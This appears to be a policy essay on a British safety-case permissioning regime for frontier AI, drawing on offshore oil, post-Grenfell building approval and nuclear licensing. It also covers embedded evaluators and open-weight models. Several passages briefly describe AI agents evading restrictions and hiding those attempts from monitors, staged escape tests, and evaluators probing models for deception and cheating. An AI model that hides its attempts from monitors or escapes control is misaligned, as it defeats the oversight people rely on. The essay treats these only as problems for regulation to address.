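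The argument about bias is stronger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, say some of Leveson's criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of a project. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible danger. They add that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities work or are worth the cost.

A sceptical regulator can help counter confirmation bias because its assessors have no stake in the company's conclusion. HSE's 588 notes suggest that their scrutiny has some effect. However, assessors start with the company's list of hazards, and after months of discussion they too may struggle to imagine that the whole argument is wrong. An AI regulator could pay a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous, and require the developer to answer that team's case as well as present its own.

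### What would carry over to AI

The 70% reduction that HSE reported in 1995 is no basis for predicting what permissioning would achieve for AI. Most of it came from three old platforms whose weaknesses engineers already knew how to correct. With AI, the newest models are likely to be the most dangerous, and developers don't yet have a proven safeguard equivalent to a platform's fire wall.

The findings about how companies behave are more useful, because AI developers face similar pressures. Oil companies with accepted safety cases let equipment decay when money was short. An AI developer racing its rivals could let a monitor fall out of date, or leave nobody on duty to read its alerts. Powell complained that companies seldom tested a safety system from end to end. An end-to-end test for an AI agent would involve staging an escape, checking that the monitor recognised it, and timing how long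 it took for a person to shut the agent down.

Montara shows that dividing responsibility can be dangerous. If one body examined a model and another examined the company's computer security, each might assume that the other had checked whether an agent could reach the internet. Developers and regulators may also repeat the mistake made with the Nimrod, by assuming that a type of model is safe anyway because millions of people have used its predecessors without a catastrophe.

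An AI regulator would want its own equivalent of leak statistics, perhaps the number of times agents tried to get round their restrictions. That count would be even harder to interpret than HSE's because agents, unlike gas leaks, could learn to avoid detection. The count could fall because agents had become better at hiding their attempts, or rise because monitoring had improved. Suppose a company's monitor detects half of all attempts in one year and 90% in the next, and the number detected rises from 100 to 120. The true number of attempts has fallen from 200 to about 133, and the number undetected has fallen from 100 to about 13.

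The largest difference is in how regulators learn. Britain and Australia improved their rules after disasters whose damage was mostly confined to one site or one stretch of sea. Harm from AI may spread further, so an AI regulator could not wait for thirty years of accident statistics before judging whether permissioning was working.

An AI regulator could run the comparison that HSE never had. It could take model updates too small to need new acceptance, choose half of them at random for a full outside examination, leave the rest to the developer's own checks, and count the serious faults found in each group over the following year. This would show fairly quickly whether outside examination finds faults that developers miss, though not how many catastrophes permissioning prevents.

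## Could a British regulator do the job?

In 2023 Britain started a permissioning regime for tall residential buildings. Two years later its regulator typically took more than three times as long as the law allowed to approve a new building. An AI regulator would have far fewer applicants, but its assessors would face harder questions. It would also have to refuse permission to some of the world's richest companies, whose models mostly come from abroad.

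### Approving buildings after Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, to review the building rules. Her 2018 report borrowed heavily from the major-hazard industries. It proposed clear duty holders, safety cases for occupied towers, and "gateways" that a project could not pass without a regulator's approval. Parliament adopted most of this in the Building Safety Act 2022 and placed the new Building Safety Regulator (BSR) inside HSE.

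At gateway two, BSR must approve the plans before anyone in England starts building a block of flats, hospital or care home that is at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Most substantial work on existing buildings of this kind needs approval too. The law gives BSR 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks on work to an existing one, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer.

In August 2025 the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, and BSR approved only 39% of applications, according to Housing Today (2026). By the following summer it was much faster but still missing its legal deadlines. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) published these figures for April to June:

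| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time to approval | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 22 weeks | 89% |
| Replacing cladding and other external repairs | 8 weeks | 35 weeks | 85% |
| Internal works | 8 weeks | 28 weeks | 73% |

The approval rates leave out applications that BSR ruled invalid or that applicants withdrew. FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors, reported 300 of these between 11 May and 1 August, against 340 decisions. BSR approved 82% of the 340, so about 44% of all applications that closed in those weeks ended in approval. The median also understates the total wait for applicants who have to start again.

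BSR and the builders share the blame for the delays. For each application, BSR used to assemble a team of building inspectors, fire specialists and structural engineers, most of whom worked for other organisations. According to Housing Today, this system was failing and let a huge backlog build up. Applicants often sent too little detail about the design, the fire strategy or how they would control the construction work, according to NFRC (2026), the roofing contractors' association. They were also slow to answer questions. Well-prepared applications move about 50% faster, according to BSR's *Building control approval application data* (2026).

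The improvement for new buildings came after BSR set up an Innovation Unit in August 2025, with specialists working in its teams. BSR still depends heavily on outsiders. By late June 2026, 152 of its own staff and 493 people from other organisations had worked on building applications.

An AI regulator would not have 1,505 open cases, as BSR did that month. But it would be tempted to borrow experts for each case, as BSR did, because few people can judge a frontier safety case and most of them work for the developers. Slow approval also leaves residents living behind dangerous cladding while BSR considers the plan to remove it. Users of an AI system would be similarly exposed if its developer had to wait for permission to repair a faulty safeguard, so the law should allow urgent repairs and have the regulator examine them afterwards.

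BSR left HSE on 27 January 2026 and became a separate body under the housing ministry. The UK government's *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026) presents the move as a step towards carrying out a recommendation of the Grenfell inquiry, so HSE's performance was not the only reason for it. The Innovation Unit had started five months earlier, which suggests that BSR could have become faster inside HSE too. Still, HSE's thirty years of assessing offshore safety cases did not prevent the backlog.

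### Keeping up with new models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later, according to the day counts in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

| | Weeks |
|---|---|
| From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 12 |
| BSR's legal limit for a new building | 12 |
| Offshore assessment of a drilling rig | About 13 |
| BSR's median for a new building, April to June 2026 | 22 |
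| Offshore assessment of a production platform | About 26 |
| BSR's median for a new building, August 2025 | 43 |

If Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 on the day it was ready for release and the assessment had taken 22 weeks, permission would have come on 10 November. By then, Fable 5.1 would have been waiting for ten weeks.

Two recent projects give a rough idea of how many assessors the work needs. METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks on one question. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, plans to have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four questions, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*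 (Apollo Research, 2026). If all six work full time, that is about 26 person-weeks per question.

If a full safety case raised twenty questions of this size, at 27 weeks each, they would take 540 weeks, or a year's work for about 12 specialists after holidays. Five developers each submitting four cases a year would keep 240 specialists busy. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, who already have other work. If only one release in four needed a new case, 60 specialists would be enough. The rule on material changes would therefore affect the size of the regulator more than almost anything else in the law.

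Staffing the regulator would probably be harder than funding it. AISI's budget was over £60 million a year in 2025, and developers could pay for assessments by the hour, as chemical companies do. But the regulator would compete with the companies it regulated for the same small group of people, and those companies pay far more.

Nuclear licensing offers a way to reduce the work. ONR licenses a company to run a particular site and attaches 36 standard conditions, which cover training, maintenance, emergency plans and the company's own organisation, among other things. Getting the licence is slow, and the company behind Sizewell C, a planned power station in Suffolk, applied in June 2020 and received its licence in May 2024. After that, conditions 19 and 21 let ONR set hold points during construction and commissioning, so it doesn't have to start again with every decision.

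An AI regulator could similarly license a developer once, after examining its security, monitoring and management, and then set hold points for each major model. At each hold point, assessors would need to check only what was new about the model and whether the licensed arrangements were still adequate for it. This should be much quicker than reading a complete safety case every 12 weeks. The main risk is that assessors would rely on an earlier judgement about monitoring that no longer held for a more capable model. A licence that took four years to get would also be useless for AI, so existing developers would need a transitional period like the one for existing oil platforms.

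### The charge of excessive caution

A regulator may be slow because it lacks staff or because it asks for too much. In 2025 the prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer, asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) proposed ways to build nuclear projects faster without making them less safe. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the taskforce's five main complaints included several regulators sharing the work with none in the lead, some decisions being disproportionate to the risk, and the law putting process before results. NEI Magazine reported that the taskforce also found a culture of "complacency and extreme risk aversion" across the sector.

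Some of the evidence came from Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset. Its regulators demanded protections that similar reactors in France and Finland did not need. The best-known example is a set of measures to protect fish, which cost about £700 million. Those measures were required by environmental law, so they are weak evidence that nuclear safety assessors ask for too much.

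In March 2026, the UK government accepted that nuclear regulation was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" (UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026)). It also accepted the principle of all 47 of the review's recommendations and aims to implement them all by the end of 2027. Mike Finnerty, chief nuclear inspector at the regulator, ONR, told S&P Global that ONR needed to modernise technically and culturally and become more agile.

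The incentives behind this kind of caution would be at least as strong in AI. Everyone will know which inspector approved a model that causes a disaster, but if an inspector delays a harmless model for six months, the people who would have benefited may never find out what they missed.

It would be harder, though, to show that an AI regulator was too cautious. Reactor physics is well understood, and Britain's nuclear regulation can be compared with that of France and Finland. Estimates of the risk from a rogue AI agent differ a hundredfold, so nobody can show that a precaution against one is out of proportion to the risk. A regulator could use this uncertainty to justify almost any demand, so the deadlines and written reasons that would guard against political pressure would be useful here too.

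Ministers have pushed both regulators in the same direction. When BSR left HSE, the government said it should become "more proportionate" while keeping the highest safety standards (UK Parliament, *Building Safety*, 2026). Both changes may well be sensible. But an AI regulator that refused an important model could expect the same pressure from a government seeking economic growth, and would have no record of safe decisions to defend itself with.

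### AISI, HSE or a new body

AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department also tries to attract AI companies to Britain, so it has much the same conflict of interest as the Department of Energy had over North Sea oil.

The power to refuse permission would also make it harder for AISI to work with developers. They give it models before release voluntarily, partly because it cannot use what it finds to block the release. If it could, a company's lawyers would want to approve every conversation between its researchers and AISI's. British aviation separates investigation from regulation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for causes without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority issues licences and enforces the rules.

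Supporters of giving AISI the power can reply that a permissioning regime needs less goodwill from companies than ordinary inspection. An inspector who has to prove a fault depends on the company for information, but a company that has to prove its model is safe harms its own application by withholding evidence. Offshore operators answer HSE's questions for this reason, although HSE can also prosecute them. The reply is less convincing about unfavourable evidence, which a company will still want to hide, and about American companies, which could decide not to apply at all.

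Completely separating AISI from the regulator wouldn't work either. If AISI's researchers found in a voluntary test that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could hardly keep this from the official about to approve the model. Developers would know this, however carefully the law separated the two bodies.

| Home for the regime | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
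| AISI | Specialists who already test frontier models | Part of a department that promotes AI; relies on voluntary access |
| HSE | Inspectors, legal powers, and protection from ministers in individual cases | Few AI specialists; its main law covers health and safety, not theft or fraud |
| New body | Parliament could design it for the task | Slow to set up |

HSE answers to the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no particular interest in selling AI. But HSE would have to recruit nearly all its AI assessors from outside, possibly from AISI, which would weaken AISI's research. A new body would have the same recruitment problem and would take longer to set up. More than six years passed between the Grenfell fire and the start of gateway two.

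Britain has twice started a specialist regulator inside HSE and moved it out later. ONR began as an agency of HSE in 2011 and became independent in 2014, and BSR followed a similar path. An AI regulator could start there too, using HSE's lawyers and enforcement procedures while it built up its own staff. AISI would do the testing under contract and someone outside AISI would decide, much as offshore assessors make a recommendation and a separate official decides. Developers would still be wary of AISI, but AISI's staff, who depend on developers' cooperation, would not have to refuse them permission.

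### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The developers have meanwhile begun to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get employee-like access. Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable for its safety decisions but couldn't publish all the evidence, because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

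OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which staff from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They will work with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. But OpenAI approves each member of the team, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results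 on internal-only models, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo also cannot publish anything it learned from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If an engineer quietly mentioned that a monitor was often switched off, Apollo would have a useful lead, but without OpenAI's confirmation it would have to find proof elsewhere before publishing.

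An offshore verifier makes an instructive comparison:

| | Offshore verifier | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the check happens | The law requires it | Anthropic chose it | OpenAI agreed to a pilot |
| Who selects the checker | The duty holder | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who else can read the full findings | HSE | Nobody outside Anthropic and METR, unless they agree | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
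| What the public can read | Usually nothing | A report, with redactions | A report on released models, with redactions |
| If the company ignores a warning | HSE can enforce the law | METR can publish | Transluce can complain to the committee and publish |

The AI evaluators are not obviously less independent than offshore verifiers, who also work for the company they check. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. The public also learns more from them than from offshore verifiers. But no regulator backs the AI evaluators. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, but no official could demand to see that evidence.

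Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a harsher case. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The paper also cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges is right about authority. Better terms of access would not fix the problem, because Anthropic could still ask METR to leave, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

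British law could turn these arrangements into verification like that used offshore by requiring each developer to have an evaluator, stating what the evaluator must be able to see, and giving the regulator the unredacted report. The social ties would be harder to remove, because nearly everyone who understands these systems knows people who build them. Rules against evaluators holding shares in developers, or people moving quickly between jobs at the two, would help a little.

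Evaluators need to work on site at the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. But most frontier developers are in California, where a British inspector has no right of entry.

### Models trained abroad

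Piper Alpha's operator was American, but the platform stood in British waters. If HSE refuses a safety case today, the owner cannot operate the installation somewhere else, because the oil it wants is under the British seabed. An AI developer can train a model in Texas and run it in Ireland for customers in Leeds, so a British regulator's refusal would not necessarily stop the model from being trained or run.

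Britain could regulate the parts of this that happen within its borders:

| Activity | What the law could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sale in Britain | An accepted safety case before the developer offers the model to British customers | Models that a developer uses only internally abroad |
| Hosting in British data centres | The data centre's owner checks that large models have permission | Models running on foreign computers |
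| Use by British organisations | Hospitals, banks and other firms run only accepted models | Criminals, and many private users |
| Training in Britain | Notification, hold points and inspection, as for a nuclear site | Almost all present frontier training |

The EU's law shows that rules on sale can apply to a model wherever its developer trained it. Britain would find such rules harder to enforce because its market is smaller, at about 3% of the world economy. A developer facing a long assessment could release its model everywhere else first. British companies would then use older models than their competitors, while the developer would lose little.

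More seriously, a refusal might not protect anyone in Britain. People near a chemical works are safer if it never opens, but a model that Britain has refused can still help an American user attack a British hospital, or escape from a laboratory in San Francisco and reach computers in Manchester. Britain would lose the model's benefits and still face much of the danger.

Rules on training would have the firmest legal basis but would cover the least activity. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and other leading developers have offices there, so British law could place duties on the people who work in those offices. But a company that disliked those duties could move the work abroad. Strict rules for domestic training alone might therefore reduce the amount of frontier research that British inspectors could oversee.

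Only the American government can enforce rules on the developers. When it restricted Anthropic's two newest models in June, British users lost access to them, and no British official had taken part in the decision.

One response is to rely on other countries' assessments. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has been able to base its decisions on approvals by selected foreign regulators, including the American one, and it aims to complete the simplest of these cases within 60 days. An AI regulator could do the same and use its own specialists for questions that nobody else had examined. That would also ease the staff shortage. But this approach needs a foreign regulator whose approvals are reliable, and Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would create one. Until it does, British assessors would have to rely on whatever the companies agreed to show them, or threaten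 to exclude them from a fairly small market.

### Models anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, even control over sale stops working. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and, at one byte each, would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte hard disk. A British regulator could order Amazon not to offer Ergo in Britain, but could not get back the copies people already had. A Chinese laboratory with no staff or customers in Britain could ignore such an order.

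Raschka measured how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model.

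If a British regulator had taken 22 weeks to assess Fable 5.1, people in Britain could have downloaded a model with a similar general score after nine weeks. The assessment would have delayed access for Anthropic's law-abiding customers and done little to keep the ability away from anyone else.

General scores may exaggerate how quickly dangerous abilities spread. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months in cyber capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag by about four and a half months in the length of task they can complete. On the cyber figures, a 22-week assessment, which is about five months, would finish roughly one to two months before open models caught up.

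A British ban on open weights would probably do little to close this gap in controls unless other countries joined it. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Rules on hosting and use would still have some effect, because running a model as large as Ergo at speed takes a server with several expensive chips. Hospitals and British cloud companies would obey a rule against running unapproved models, but a criminal gang could rent the chips abroad.

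The regulator could use the time before an open model catches up to get vulnerable software repaired. If assessors found that a closed model could break into a common type of hospital software, they would have perhaps six months to get it fixed before anyone could download a model with the same ability. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Requiring developers to submit models before internal use would therefore give hospitals more warning than requiring it at release.
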